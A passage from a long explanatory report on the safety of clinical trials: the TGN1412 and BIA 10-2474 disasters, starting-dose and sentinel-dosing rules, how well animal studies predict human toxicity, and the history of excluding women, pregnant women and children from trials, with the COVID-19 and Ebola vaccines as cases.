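The monkey tests missed the danger because monkey T cells differ from ours. Scientists who examined the drug after the trial found that effector memory T cells carry CD28 in people but not in cynomolgus monkeys. These cells react fast because they have already encountered an infection, and they were probably the main source of the cytokines. The antibody could bind to monkey CD28, so a binding test alone would have suggested that the monkey was a suitable species.

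Tests on human blood cells had also given no warning. In a dish, TGN1412 barely stimulated the cells when it floated freely in the liquid. They reacted only when scientists fixed the antibody to a surface. There had been one weak sign in the monkeys. The review *TGN1412* noted a low-level release of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution.

The drug harmed the first man because of the starting dose, and it harmed five more because the infusions were so close together. The unit began at 8 a.m. and started another infusion every ten minutes, so the eighth was due at 9.10. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. Even if the first man given the drug had been the first to fall ill, staff would have been starting the sixth infusion by then. A two-hour pause after the first man would probably have spared the other five. *UK report recommends better planning for phase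 I drug trials* (Mayor, 2007) reports that a Royal Statistical Society working party (2007) found the design unsuited to the trial's own aim of testing safety.

### Starting from the lowest active dose

After Northwick Park, drug developers and regulators gave more weight to the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose that scientists expect to have any effect in a person. Sims asked why anyone should start with the highest dose they think is safe rather than the lowest dose they think is active.

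She estimated the MABEL for TGN1412 in two ways. In laboratory tests, the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 milligrams, or about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram. Her other estimate, based on 10% receptor occupancy, was about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.

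| | Calculation from toxicity | Calculation from biological effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No harm in monkeys at 50 mg/kg | Human T-cell growth and CD28 occupancy |
| Human dose before any safety factor | 16 mg/kg | 0.001 to 0.003 mg/kg |
| Starting dose | 1.6 mg/kg (TeGenero gave 0.1) | 0.001 mg/kg |

The suggested starting dose was a hundredth of what the men received. To reach it from the monkey results, TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000, which no reviewer would have thought to apply. The problem was basing the dose on harm to monkeys, and a larger safety factor would not have solved it.

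Sims made her calculation in hindsight, and nobody knew how the mouse antibody compared in strength with TGN1412. A later trial gives her approach some support. Another company revived TGN1412 as TAB08 and started healthy volunteers at 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram, a thousandth of the 2006 dose. Tabares and colleagues (2014), in *Human regulatory T cells are selectively activated by low-dose application of the CD28 superagonist TGN1412/TAB08*, reported that the investigators raised the dose to 0.007 milligrams per kilogram without causing a cytokine storm.

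MABEL has no standard formula. Scientists have to combine evidence on how the drug binds, how it affects human cells and which doses are active in animals, and they need to know what the drug's target does. Starting at such a low dose can also make a trial much longer. If TeGenero had begun at 0.001 mg/kg and doubled the dose each time, it would have needed seven increases to pass the first dose it gave. Very small doses are hard to deliver accurately, because some of the drug may stick to the container or the infusion tube.

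The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which revised a guideline the agency had issued after Northwick Park, lets companies base the starting dose on the lowest dose expected to have a biological effect in humans (the MABEL), the pharmacologically active dose, or the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals (the NOAEL). The choice depends on how uncertain they are about the drug's target and the relevance of the animal results. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the pharmacologically active dose. For patients, a dose far too low to help may be inappropriate, particularly if they have advanced cancer and little time.

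### One volunteer before the rest

Sentinel dosing means giving a new dose to one volunteer and watching the result before dosing anyone else. The Expert Scientific Group recommended it for novel, higher-risk drugs in its interim report, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The group also suggested that a drug affecting the immune system might be better tested first in patients with the disease it is meant to treat. In its final report, the group asked for independent expert advice before regulators approved a high-risk trial, and for better sharing of unpublished trial results. Applied Clinical Trials noted that the recommendations covered only first-in-human trials, although the group urged similar caution when a risky drug moved to a distinct new population.

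In a trial with a placebo, the staff can give one person the drug and another the placebo at the same time, so that nobody knows who received which. They then wait, review the results and decide whether to continue. The European Medicines Agency now expects this for every cohort, meaning each group of volunteers who receive a new dose. A company must give a scientific reason to skip it.

Sentinel dosing reduces the number of people harmed, but somebody still has to go first, and it protects the others only from harm that appears during the wait. An hour or two would have been enough for TGN1412. If a drug accumulates or does its damage slowly, the sentinel may still look well when the staff dose the others.

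A low starting dose does not remove the danger either, because the trial is designed to raise it. The effect of some drugs grows gradually with the dose, but that of others goes from almost nothing to almost complete over a narrow range, so a cohort that felt nothing is poor evidence of how the next one will react. Sims suggested that investigators use the first volunteers' results to correct their predictions before each increase. They could also split a dose over three days, giving 10%, then 30%, then 60%, which would let them stop partway.

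### BIA 10-2474

Ten years after Northwick Park, a trial run by the contract company Biotrial in Rennes, France, went wrong at a much later stage. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Its developer, the Portuguese company Bial, hoped to use it to treat pain and other conditions.

*Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, 2016) reports that 84 healthy volunteers had taken the drug by January 2016 without a severe reaction. Some had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others had taken 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 milligrams a day for ten days. In the fifth repeated-dose cohort, six men took 50 milligrams a day and two took a placebo.

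On the fifth day, one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition worsened rapidly, and he became brain-dead and died on 17 January. Scans showed damage deep in the brain. Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017) counted the other five men as seriously injured, which is probably too many. All five went to hospital, but Kerbrat and colleagues, who had consent to describe four of the six cases, reported that one of these four never had symptoms. Of the two survivors they described as ill, one was left with memory problems and the other with poor coordination.

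The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, faulted Biotrial's response after the first man fell ill. The company dosed the others without finding out enough about his condition or telling them he was ill, so they could not reconsider whether to continue. It was also slow to inform the regulator. These failings exposed five people to another dose of a drug that had probably just injured the first man, though they did not cause his death.

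A separate committee of scientists, convened by the French medicines agency, criticised the choice of doses. Much smaller amounts already blocked FAAH almost completely, so investigators could learn little more about the intended effect from higher doses, which could also affect other targets. The earlier increases between repeated-dose cohorts had each doubled the dose, but the last multiplied it by two and a half, when a cautious design would have used smaller steps. By the fifth day, each man in the last cohort had taken 250 milligrams, more than the 200 that each man in the previous cohort took over ten days.

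The committee found nothing in the animal studies that clearly predicted the injury, whose exact cause remains uncertain. Van Esbroeck and colleagues (2017) found in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474* that the drug also blocked several other enzymes that process fats in human cells, including nerve cells. They suggested that this might have disturbed the nervous system's metabolism, but did not prove that it caused the brain cell death in Rennes.

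### The European rules of 2017

The Rennes trial prompted a revised European guideline, which took effect in February 2018. The earlier version concentrated on the first dose. *Commentary on the EMA Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (van Gerven and Bonelli, 2018) explains that the new one also covers early trials with integrated protocols, which combine several studies in one plan, such as studies of single doses, repeated doses and doses with food. This saves time, but investigators may have only days to review one part before starting the next.

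The European Medicines Agency now expects a company to state in advance the largest dose increase between cohorts, the maximum number of cohorts and the highest exposure it will allow. Exposure means how much of the drug gets into the blood, which can rise faster than the dose. For healthy volunteers, the maximum exposure should generally stay within the range that produces the intended effect. Once the drug has fully blocked or activated its target, there is usually no reason to raise the dose further. Trials in healthy people should not raise the dose just to find out how much they can tolerate, as cancer trials commonly do.

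The protocol must also contain rules for stopping. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops if:

- one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused
- two volunteers in the same cohort have severe reactions that don't meet the definition of serious, even if different organs are affected
- in most trials, any one volunteer's exposure goes over the limit, whatever the cohort's average.

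In this context, "severe" describes intensity, and "serious" describes consequences such as death, a stay in hospital or lasting disability. Investigators may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule for halting escalation. When a serious problem appears, the company must tell the investigators and the volunteers before the next planned dose.

At Rennes, the exposure limit would have mattered most, because it would probably have ruled out 50 milligrams a day. The stopping rule and the duty to inform would have prevented the sixth dose, assuming staff recognised the first man's illness as a possible reaction to the drug. Sentinel dosing would have helped only if the sentinel had started at least five days before the others. The guideline lets the company decide how long to wait, but the company must base the decision on how long the drug lasts in the body and how uncertain its effects are.

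### Fialuridine

Some harm takes so long to appear that neither a low first dose nor a sentinel would reveal it. In 1993, 15 patients at the US National Institutes of Health began a planned 24-week phase 2 trial of fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B. *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995) reports that one patient suddenly developed liver failure in the thirteenth week. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone at once, but seven patients in all developed severe liver damage, some after stopping the drug. Five died, and the other two survived because they received liver transplants.

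People had already taken fialuridine in shorter trials, so this was not a first-in-human study. Neither those trials nor the animal studies had revealed the danger to the liver. The drug damages mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and the damage builds up over weeks. Human mitochondria have a transporter that carries the drug inside. Rat and mouse mitochondria lack it, so even a longer study in those animals might have missed the effect. Scientists later reproduced the delayed liver damage in woodchucks, which can carry a virus similar to hepatitis B but are not a standard species for safety testing.

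The disease made the danger harder to recognise, because doctors expect abnormal liver test results in patients with hepatitis B, and a temporary rise can be a sign that treatment is working. A stopping rule based on liver tests would have needed to separate the drug's effect from the disease's.

### How often volunteers come to harm

These cases are famous partly because they are rare. *Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (Emanuel, Bedarida and colleagues, 2015), the largest analysis of healthy volunteers, pooled 475 trials with 27,185 participants. The median trial had no serious or severe adverse events. There were about 1,150 mild events, such as headaches and drowsiness, and about 46 moderate ones per 1,000 participants.

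All of these trials took place between 2004 and 2011 at three units run by Pfizer, a large company. A small company testing its first drug at a contractor's unit may have a worse safety record, and the TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 trials were both outside the sample. A median also doesn't reflect rare disasters. It would still have been zero if one of the 475 trials had put six people in intensive care.

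Deaths are rarer still. Trial specialists counted 12 reported deaths in phase 1 trials worldwide over about fifty years, and thought the drug might have caused five of them. They put the risk of such a death at one in 500,000 participants, which implies about 2.5 million participants. Nobody kept a register of phase 1 volunteers for most of that time, so the total must be an estimate, and some deaths may have gone unreported.

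Low rates of harm don't show that the animal studies predicted harm well, because low starting doses, small dose increases and close monitoring also protect volunteers. Most phase 1 trials also last only days or weeks, and those in Emanuel's analysis averaged only about 57 participants. If a drug seriously harms one person in a hundred, a trial of that size will miss the harm more often than not, even if everyone takes the full dose.

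### How well animal studies predict human toxicity

Researchers have measured the accuracy of animal studies in several ways that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of human toxicities that animals also showed. Positive predictive value is the chance that a toxicity seen in animals will appear in people. Negative predictive value is the chance that a toxicity not seen in animals will also be absent in people. Negative predictive value matters most to a volunteer about to take a first dose, because the trial would not normally go ahead if the animals had shown serious harm at similar exposures.

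The most cited study is by Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000), *Concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals in humans and in animals*. Twelve drug companies supplied 150 compounds that had caused 221 toxicities in people. In 71% of cases, at least one animal species had shown a comparable toxicity. Studies in non-rodents alone identified 63% and studies in rodents alone 43%, so adding rodents to non-rodents gained only eight percentage points. Of the toxicities that animals showed, 94% appeared in studies lasting a month or less, which supports starting short human trials before the long animal studies are finished.

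The 71% measures only sensitivity, though people sometimes quote it as the chance that an animal result is right. Every compound in the sample had harmed people, so the study could not measure how often animal tests give false alarms, or how often a drug that looks safe in animals turns out to be safe in people.

In *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials* (2017), Monticello, Jones and colleagues compared animal and phase 1 results for 182 molecules, organ system by organ system. They worked through the IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies. Animal studies detected 48% of the toxicities seen in people (sensitivity), and 43% of the toxicities found in animals also appeared in people (positive predictive value). When animals showed no toxicity, people also showed none in 86% of cases (negative predictive value). When people showed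 no toxicity, animals had also shown none in 84% of cases (specificity). The researchers concluded that the absence of toxicity in animals strongly predicts its absence in people.

That conclusion needs some care. Taken together, the four percentages imply that people had an adverse effect in about one comparison out of five. For 1,000 comparisons, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Effect in people | No effect in people | Total |
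|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No toxicity in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Harm to any one organ is uncommon in phase 1, so someone who ignored the animal results and always predicted "no effect" would be right 80% of the time. A clean animal result improves that to about 86%, though most of that figure still reflects the low rate of harm. A positive animal result changes the odds more, raising the chance of a human effect from 20% to 43%.

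Critics of animal testing have made a similar point. *An analysis of the use of dogs in predicting human toxicology and drug safety* (Bailey, Thew and Balls, 2013) argued that a lack of toxicity in dogs gives virtually no evidence that a drug will be safe in people. Thew ran a British campaign against animal experiments, while the IQ Consortium's members depend on regulators accepting their animal studies, so each side had an interest in its conclusion. The consortium's figures fall between the two claims. Clean results in animals are some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than the "86%" figure suggests.

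The widely reported *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 122 articles covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Half of the treatments reached a study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won approval. Positive results in animals and people agreed 86% of the time. These figures concern whether treatments work. The 5% approval rate does not mean that animal tests wrongly predicted safety for the other 95%, since companies also drop drugs that are ineffective or unprofitable.

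When a drug badly harms animals, the company usually abandons it, so nobody learns what it would have done to people. The estimates of predictive value all leave out such drugs, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Some of the drugs would have injured volunteers, so the animal studies prevented harm, but others would have been harmless or even useful. The IQ Consortium's table includes none of them, because all 182 of its molecules had been given to people. The positive predictive value of 43% therefore applies to animal findings mild enough for a trial to go ahead.

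Animal results also affect how investigators test the drugs that do reach people. If rats develop liver damage at a certain exposure, investigators keep volunteers well below it and check their livers often. If the volunteers show no damage, the rat result counts as a false alarm, although people might have suffered the same damage at a higher dose. A short phase 1 trial can also make animal tests look more accurate than they are, because a drug like fialuridine could pass through it without trouble and count as a correct prediction of safety.

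Researchers could fill the gap only by giving people drugs that had seriously harmed animals, which no ethics committee would allow in healthy volunteers. The methods that the FDA wants to use in place of animals will have the same problem. Developers can check an organ-on-chip against drugs that people have already taken, including some that injured them. But they have no human results for the drugs that were stopped after animal studies. If a chip shows no harm from one of those drugs, they can't tell whether the animal result was a false alarm or the chip missed a real danger.

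## Who is kept out until further studies are done

For half a century, regulators have wanted evidence beyond the animal studies required for a first trial before anyone gives an experimental drug to a child, a pregnant woman or a woman who could become pregnant. Each exclusion is meant to end once the missing studies are done, but often nobody has been obliged to do them, and some exclusions have continued after their stated conditions were met.

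### The 1977 guideline and its reversal

In 1977, in its first formal advice on women in trials, the FDA recommended excluding women of childbearing potential from phase 1 and early phase 2. The term covered any premenopausal woman who was physically able to conceive, including single women and women on the pill. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Proposed Amendment to Clinical Hold Regulations* (1997), these women could join later trials once the company had completed animal studies of birth defects and female fertility, and earlier trials had provided some evidence that the drug worked.

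FDA's *Gender Studies in Product Development*, the summary of a 1995 workshop, explains why women who could become pregnant were kept out of early drug trials. Companies often ran their first trials before they had finished testing for birth defects, and those trials offered volunteers no clear medical benefit to weigh against a risk to a fetus. The precedents included thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol (DES), which doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage and which caused cancer years later in some of the daughters of women who took it.

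The FDA exempted trials for life-threatening diseases, but some researchers kept women out of those as well. By January 1992, the US government's main network of AIDS trials had enrolled 14,799 people, of whom 1,151, or 8%, were women. Women were a minority of American AIDS patients at the time, so exclusion can't account for the whole imbalance. Still, advisers to the government doubted that the trials included enough women to show how the drugs affected them.

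By then official attitudes were changing. *Women's Participation in Clinical Research* records that in 1990 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, announced that applicants would need a "compelling" reason to leave out either sex. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA to Change Drug Research Policy on Women* quoted FDA Commissioner David Kessler as saying that women had too often been "included as an afterthought". In July 1993, FDA (1993) announced that it was revising the 1977 policy and asking companies to look for differences in how men and women respond to drugs.

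The new guideline left it to patients, investigators, the company and the institutional review board (the committee that reviews a trial's ethics) to decide whether women who could become pregnant should take part. It did not require any particular trial to admit women, and many still excluded them. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* reported that about a quarter of some 4,000 trials examined from the previous three years excluded women solely because they might become pregnant. In *FDA to mandate women in clinical trials*, the agency's deputy commissioner, Mary Pendergast, conceded that the voluntary system "wasn't working successfully enough".

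Most of these exclusions were probably in trials for less serious conditions or in healthy volunteers. A quarter of 4,000 trials over three years is more than 300 a year. The FDA searched the files of four review divisions for trials in life-threatening illnesses and found 43 over 20 months that excluded women who could become pregnant. From these it projected about 62 such trials a year across the agency, which together excluded roughly 400 women a year. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different data.

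Companies and review boards had several reasons to keep excluding women after the FDA stopped recommending it. *Impact of Current Federal Regulations on the Inclusion of Female Subjects* noted that researchers, review boards and lawyers read federal rules as prohibiting or limiting women's participation, but argued that studies could include women, even pregnant women, under those rules. Companies also feared lawsuits. Janice Bush of the Janssen Research Foundation told the FDA workshop that in many states a child harmed by a parent's medical decision can sue on reaching adulthood. Companies could avoid this risk by excluding women, and until 2000 they faced no penalty for doing so.

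### A hold for leaving people out

A clinical hold is an order that a trial may not start or must stop, and the FDA usually issues one because it considers the trial unsafe. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Amendment to Clinical Hold Regulations* (2000) also allows a hold on a trial for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes if the company has excluded men or women with the disease because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

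The rule also covers indirect exclusion, such as admitting only women who have been sterilised or setting a weight requirement that few women meet and the study doesn't need. A company may run a trial in men alone if it runs another that admits women, either at the same time or within a reasonable period agreed with the agency. Since a hold under this rule doesn't mean the drug is dangerous, patients already in the trial can usually continue treatment.

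One commenter on the proposal wanted something close to the 1977 policy. The commenter argued that all new drugs might cause birth defects, so women who could become pregnant should wait until phases 1 and 2 had shown that a drug was generally safe and effective. The FDA replied that a woman with a life-threatening disease might gain more from the trial than she risked, and that contraception, abstinence and pregnancy tests could reduce the risk to a fetus. If a drug clearly causes birth defects, the trial can require particular methods of contraception.

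Another commenter wanted companies to keep the right to exclude women until Congress protected the companies from lawsuits. The agency answered that it had found no reported case in which a court held a company liable after adequate warnings or informed consent. In the cases it cited about experimental drugs given to pregnant women, the women said nobody had told them they were in a study. The reply was fair, but the lack of cases was weaker evidence than it appeared, because companies had kept most pregnant women out of trials and few such lawsuits could have arisen.

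The rule doesn't apply to trials conducted only in healthy volunteers, which include most first-in-human trials outside cancer, and it sets no quota for women. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), "women with reproductive potential" does not include pregnant women. AIDS campaigners disagreed about the proposal. In POZ's *Girls on Trial* (1998), Terry McGovern of the HIV Law Project welcomed the FDA's first power to stop a trial on these grounds, while another advocate, Linda Meredith, wanted the agency to require companies to include women and expected the rule to change nothing. The FDA intended to use the hold only as a last resort, after talking to the company. FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* still lists these grounds for a hold.

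### The present conditions for women

The ICH guideline M3(R2) now allows women into early trials under conditions that limit the chance of exposing a fetus before anyone knows much about the danger. A company can study the danger in animals, prevent pregnancy during the trial, or do both. The table gives the main conditions in EMA's version.

| Who takes part | What the company must generally finish first |
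|---|---|
| Women past menopause or permanently sterilised | The usual repeated-dose studies, with an examination of the female reproductive organs |
| Women who could become pregnant, in a short trial (about 2 weeks) with intensive control of pregnancy risk | The same; no study of embryos or fetuses |
| Up to 150 women who could become pregnant, for up to 3 months, with precautions | Preliminary studies of embryos and fetuses in two species |
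| More women, or longer treatment, before phase 3 | In the EU and Japan, the definitive studies of embryos and fetuses; in the United States, these can wait until phase 3 if the women take precautions |
| Women who could become pregnant, in phase 3 | The definitive studies and a female fertility study |
| Women not using highly effective contraception, or who may already be pregnant | All the female reproductive toxicity studies and the full genotoxicity battery |

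The precautions include pregnancy tests, admission to the trial only after a confirmed menstrual period, and highly effective contraception, meaning a method with a failure rate below 1% per year when used correctly. If the women use hormonal contraceptives, the company must consider whether its drug could make the contraceptives less effective. It must also tell volunteers what it knows about reproductive harm from the drug and similar drugs. If it knows nothing relevant, it must tell them that there may be unidentified risks.

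For a preliminary study, scientists dose at least six pregnant animals per group throughout the period when the organs form. They check how many fetuses survived, weigh them, and examine them externally and internally. In the definitive study, they use larger groups and also examine the skeletons. According to EMA's text, well-designed preliminary studies can detect most of the findings that would raise concern about enrolling women.

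The limits of 150 women and three months rest on a calculation. About 17% of women who start trying to conceive become pregnant in each menstrual cycle. Among women in past phase 3 trials, who were encouraged to avoid pregnancy, the rate was below 0.1% per cycle. Three months is about three cycles, so the expected number of pregnancies is less than:

150 women × 3 cycles × 0.001 = 0.45

The rule accepts some fetal exposure. If a hundred drugs each went through such a trial, as many as 45 women might become pregnant while taking a drug that had passed only preliminary tests. The number would rise if the women were unusually fertile or less careful about contraception, and the guideline allows the limits to be adjusted for the population.

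The order of studies has other exceptions. A company may enrol women without any study of embryos or fetuses if the disease mainly affects women, the trial can't meet its aims without them, and the precautions are sufficient. Scientists think monoclonal antibodies reach the human embryo only in small amounts while its organs form, so the embryo and fetal studies for these drugs can run during phase 3. The company can wait until it applies to sell the drug to submit a further study, which follows the offspring of treated animals after birth.

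M3(R2) permits companies to enrol women at each of these stages but doesn't require it. Although the 1977 condition no longer applies, a company can still test its first doses only in healthy men, which saves the cost of pregnancy tests and preliminary studies.

### Pregnant women and children

Contraception can't lower the risk to a fetus when a woman is already pregnant. Before a trial includes pregnant women, the company must finish all the female reproductive toxicity studies and the full genotoxicity battery. It must also assess safety data from people who have already taken the drug. A pregnant woman would therefore not normally be the first person to take a new drug.

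Children also usually enter trials after adults. According to EMA's text, the most relevant evidence for a trial in children is normally safety data from adults who have taken the drug. The company also needs repeated-dose studies in adult animals, the safety pharmacology core battery and the full genotoxicity tests. It may need studies of fertility or development, depending on the children's age and sex. Studies of embryos and fetuses are not critical for trials in boys or prepubescent girls.

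A company should consider studies in young animals only if the existing animal and human data, including data on related drugs, are not enough to support a trial in children. One species, preferably a rodent, is then generally enough. Regulators generally don't consider these studies important for a trial that gives a child one to three doses to measure how the body handles the drug. If a long trial needs them, the company must finish them before the first child takes the drug. For a disease that occurs only in children, there may be little experience with the drug in adults, and the regulator decides case by case how much is necessary.

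For children, the law also gives companies a reason to produce the evidence. Since 2003, the FDA has been able to require studies in children for many new drugs if the disease they treat also occurs in children. Since 1997, companies that complete paediatric studies requested by the agency have been able to earn six extra months without generic competition. The European Union has had a similar system since 2007. Companies can often postpone the studies until adults have the drug, so children may still wait years, but the companies remain responsible for completing the studies.

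### Protection of the fetus and the missing evidence

One argument for excluding pregnant women is that a woman can accept a risk for herself, but a fetus can't consent to it, and the damage may last for the child's whole life. In a phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers, neither the woman nor the fetus stands to gain medically. Some harms would also appear too late to be detected in the trial, as happened with DES, which caused cancers in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant that appeared only when the daughters had grown up.

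Another argument for waiting is that most new drugs fail. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If pregnant women joined phase 1 trials, most of the drugs their fetuses were exposed to would never be prescribed. Waiting until a drug has shown some benefit avoids much of that exposure.

The case against excluding pregnant women from trials begins with the fact that they have asthma, epilepsy, depression and infections, and that once drugs are approved, doctors use them to treat pregnant women whether or not anyone has studied the drugs in pregnancy. In *The Second Wave*, Lyerly, Little and Faden (2008) gave four reasons to include pregnant women in research: they need effective treatment; research can show which drugs are safe for the fetus; without evidence, doctors may withhold drugs that women need; and pregnant women should not be shut out of trials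 that offer a direct benefit. They argued that researchers should have to justify exclusion.

For example, American obstetricians recommended the antibiotic amoxicillin for pregnant women exposed to anthrax before anyone had studied what dose they would need. Researchers later found that pregnant women clear the drug so quickly that it might never reach a protective level in their blood. A woman could have taken the whole course and exposed her fetus to the drug without being protected.

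These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different stages of testing. The failure rate is a good reason to keep pregnant women out of phase 1, since most drugs at that stage will later be rejected. It is a much weaker reason in phase 3, when the drug may be on sale within a year or two. Excluding pregnant women at that stage only moves the first fetal exposures to ordinary practice, where there is no control group and doctors may not report the outcome.

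*Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (National Academies, 2024) found little evidence that companies had been held liable for including pregnant or breastfeeding women in trials. It noted that excluding them can increase a company's exposure to lawsuits later, since far more women take an untested drug after it goes on sale than would in a trial. The report recommended that Congress authorise the FDA to require research relevant to pregnancy and offer incentives for it, much as it had for children. As in 2000, the small number of lawsuits partly reflects the small number of trials, so a company's lawyers could reasonably remain cautious without some legal protection.

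### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines tested both arguments unusually clearly, because pregnant women faced a serious disease at the same time as everyone else. Pfizer and Moderna began their large American trials on 27 July 2020 and excluded pregnant women from both. They required contraception, but some participants became pregnant anyway. By the first authorisations, Pfizer had reported 23 pregnancies and Moderna 13, about half of them in women given a placebo. These were far too few to show whether the vaccines were safe in pregnancy.

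The animal studies came very late. Moderna's study in pregnant rats found no harm to the animals' fertility or offspring, but the company submitted it to the FDA only on 4 December 2020, two weeks before the agency authorised the vaccine. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, before the company had completed its study, and the official instructions noted this and advised against use in pregnancy. In February 2021 Pfizer announced that it had finished the rat study and found no harm, and it began a trial meant to enrol about 4,000 pregnant women. The trial enrolled fewer than 400. By then health authorities were starting to offer the vaccine to pregnant women, and few women wanted to risk receiving a placebo.

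At the end of December 2020, Britain let pregnant women at high risk consider vaccination, and in April 2021 it offered them the vaccine on the same schedule as other people of their age. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention initially told pregnant women that they could choose to be vaccinated, but did not recommend it until 11 August 2021. Most of the evidence for these changes in advice came from women who had chosen to be vaccinated before anyone had tested the vaccines in pregnancy. *Preliminary Findings of mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine Safety in Pregnant Persons* (Shimabukuro and colleagues, 2021) used reports from more than 35,000 of them and found no obvious safety problem.

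Vaccine uptake among pregnant women remained low. The CDC estimated that 31% of pregnant Americans were fully vaccinated by 18 September 2021, and by the end of that month it had counted 161 deaths among pregnant women with COVID-19. *SARS-CoV-2 infection and COVID-19 vaccination rates in pregnant women in Scotland* (Stock and colleagues, 2022) reported that only 32% of women who gave birth in October 2021 had received two doses, compared with 77% of all women aged 18 to 44. Of 104 critical care admissions of pregnant women with the virus, 102 were of unvaccinated women.

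The exclusion from the trials was only one cause of this difference. False rumours about infertility were widespread, and many women avoid any medicine in pregnancy. But for months doctors could not cite a trial, and official advice offered a choice without a recommendation, which gave hesitant women little reassurance.

Finishing a rat study before vaccinating pregnant women was a reasonable condition, because in July 2020 nobody knew that the vaccines would prove safe, and most of them used a technology that had never been in an approved product. The avoidable delay was in starting the rat studies, which the companies could have begun in time for the large trials. Pregnant women could then have joined a trial in the autumn of 2020, while a placebo group was still acceptable. M3(R2) requires these studies before pregnant women take part, but sets no date by which a company must start them.

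### The Ebola vaccine in Congo

Deciding whether to vaccinate pregnant women against Ebola was harder. The disease kills a large share of those who catch it, and almost all of their fetuses and newborns die. The vaccine used in the Democratic Republic of Congo, rVSV-ZEBOV, contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, so it might in theory infect a fetus. An earlier trial in Guinea had shown that the vaccine protected people very well, but the investigators had excluded pregnant women.

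When an outbreak began in eastern Congo in August 2018, health workers offered the vaccine to patients' contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. The vaccine was still unlicensed, and the protocol initially excluded pregnant and breastfeeding women, even when the rest of their household could be vaccinated. In 2019, with the outbreak still spreading, the authorities began allowing vaccination for breastfeeding women and women past the first three months of pregnancy.

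Officials reversed the exclusion because they weighed the same uncertainty about the vaccine against a disease that was killing people nearby, not because a safety study in pregnant women had been completed. The argument that exclusion protects the fetus fails most plainly in such a case, because exclusion left the fetus exposed to a virus far more dangerous than any plausible effect of the vaccine.

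The concern about the vaccine was still legitimate, and later data did not remove it. *Pregnancy Outcomes among Women Receiving rVSVΔ-ZEBOV-GP Ebola Vaccine* (Legardy-Williams et al., 2020) reports on women in a Sierra Leone trial who conceived around the time of vaccination, although the trial excluded pregnant women. Fourteen of 31 vaccinated women lost the pregnancy (45%), compared with 11 of 33 unvaccinated women (33%). With so few women, chance could easily explain the difference, and the true effect might be anything from a moderate reduction in risk to two and a half times the risk. None of the 44 babies doctors examined had a birth defect. These figures would hardly change the decision for a woman whose sister has Ebola, but a healthy traveller planning a pregnancy might reasonably wait to be vaccinated.

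### The draft guideline on pregnancy and breastfeeding

ICH is preparing a guideline, E21, under which companies would have to consider from the start whether to include pregnant and breastfeeding women in trials of any product that women of childbearing age are likely to use. A company that decided against collecting data on pregnancy should have a reason. The draft, endorsed in May 2025, appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Inclusion of pregnant and breastfeeding individuals in clinical trials* (2025).

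The draft keeps the order of evidence in M3(R2). Before a trial admits pregnant women, the company should evaluate the relevant animal studies, or validated alternatives, and will usually need data from people who are not pregnant. It then weighs the expected benefits against the risks. If the balance is favourable, it can recruit pregnant women, stop requiring contraception, let women who become pregnant stay in the trial, or design a separate study. Unlike M3(R2), the draft instructs the company to gather more data if the balance is not yet favourable, unless it has a good reason not to study the drug in pregnancy.

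Until the evidence is ready, trials would typically still require contraception. The draft asks companies to expect some pregnancies anyway, as happened in the vaccine trials, and to decide case by case whether the woman should continue in the trial. Stopping would often be right, but it might allow a serious disease to return or leave her with only a more dangerous drug. If she continues, she must consent again as a pregnant participant.

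Signs of danger would not always rule out a trial. Malaria harms both mother and fetus, and the standard drugs for some other diseases can cause birth defects, so an imperfect new drug might still be an improvement. The European Medicines Agency's text also acknowledges that a trial with a modest number of pregnant women can establish the right dose but will probably miss a rare birth defect. Companies would therefore need to follow the children after birth, sometimes beyond the end of the trial, and keep collecting data once the drug is on sale.

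E21 is not yet in force. According to Mondaq's *FDA announces availability of ICH draft guidance* (2025), the FDA issued the draft for comment in July 2025. *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*, from the first half of 2026, reports that experts still have to work through the comments and that the final version is not expected until early 2028. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only one guideline, on the conduct of trials, as adopted in final form at the ICH assembly that June. Even the final E21 will be guidance and will not give regulators any new power to compel studies.

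### Minors and AI chatbots

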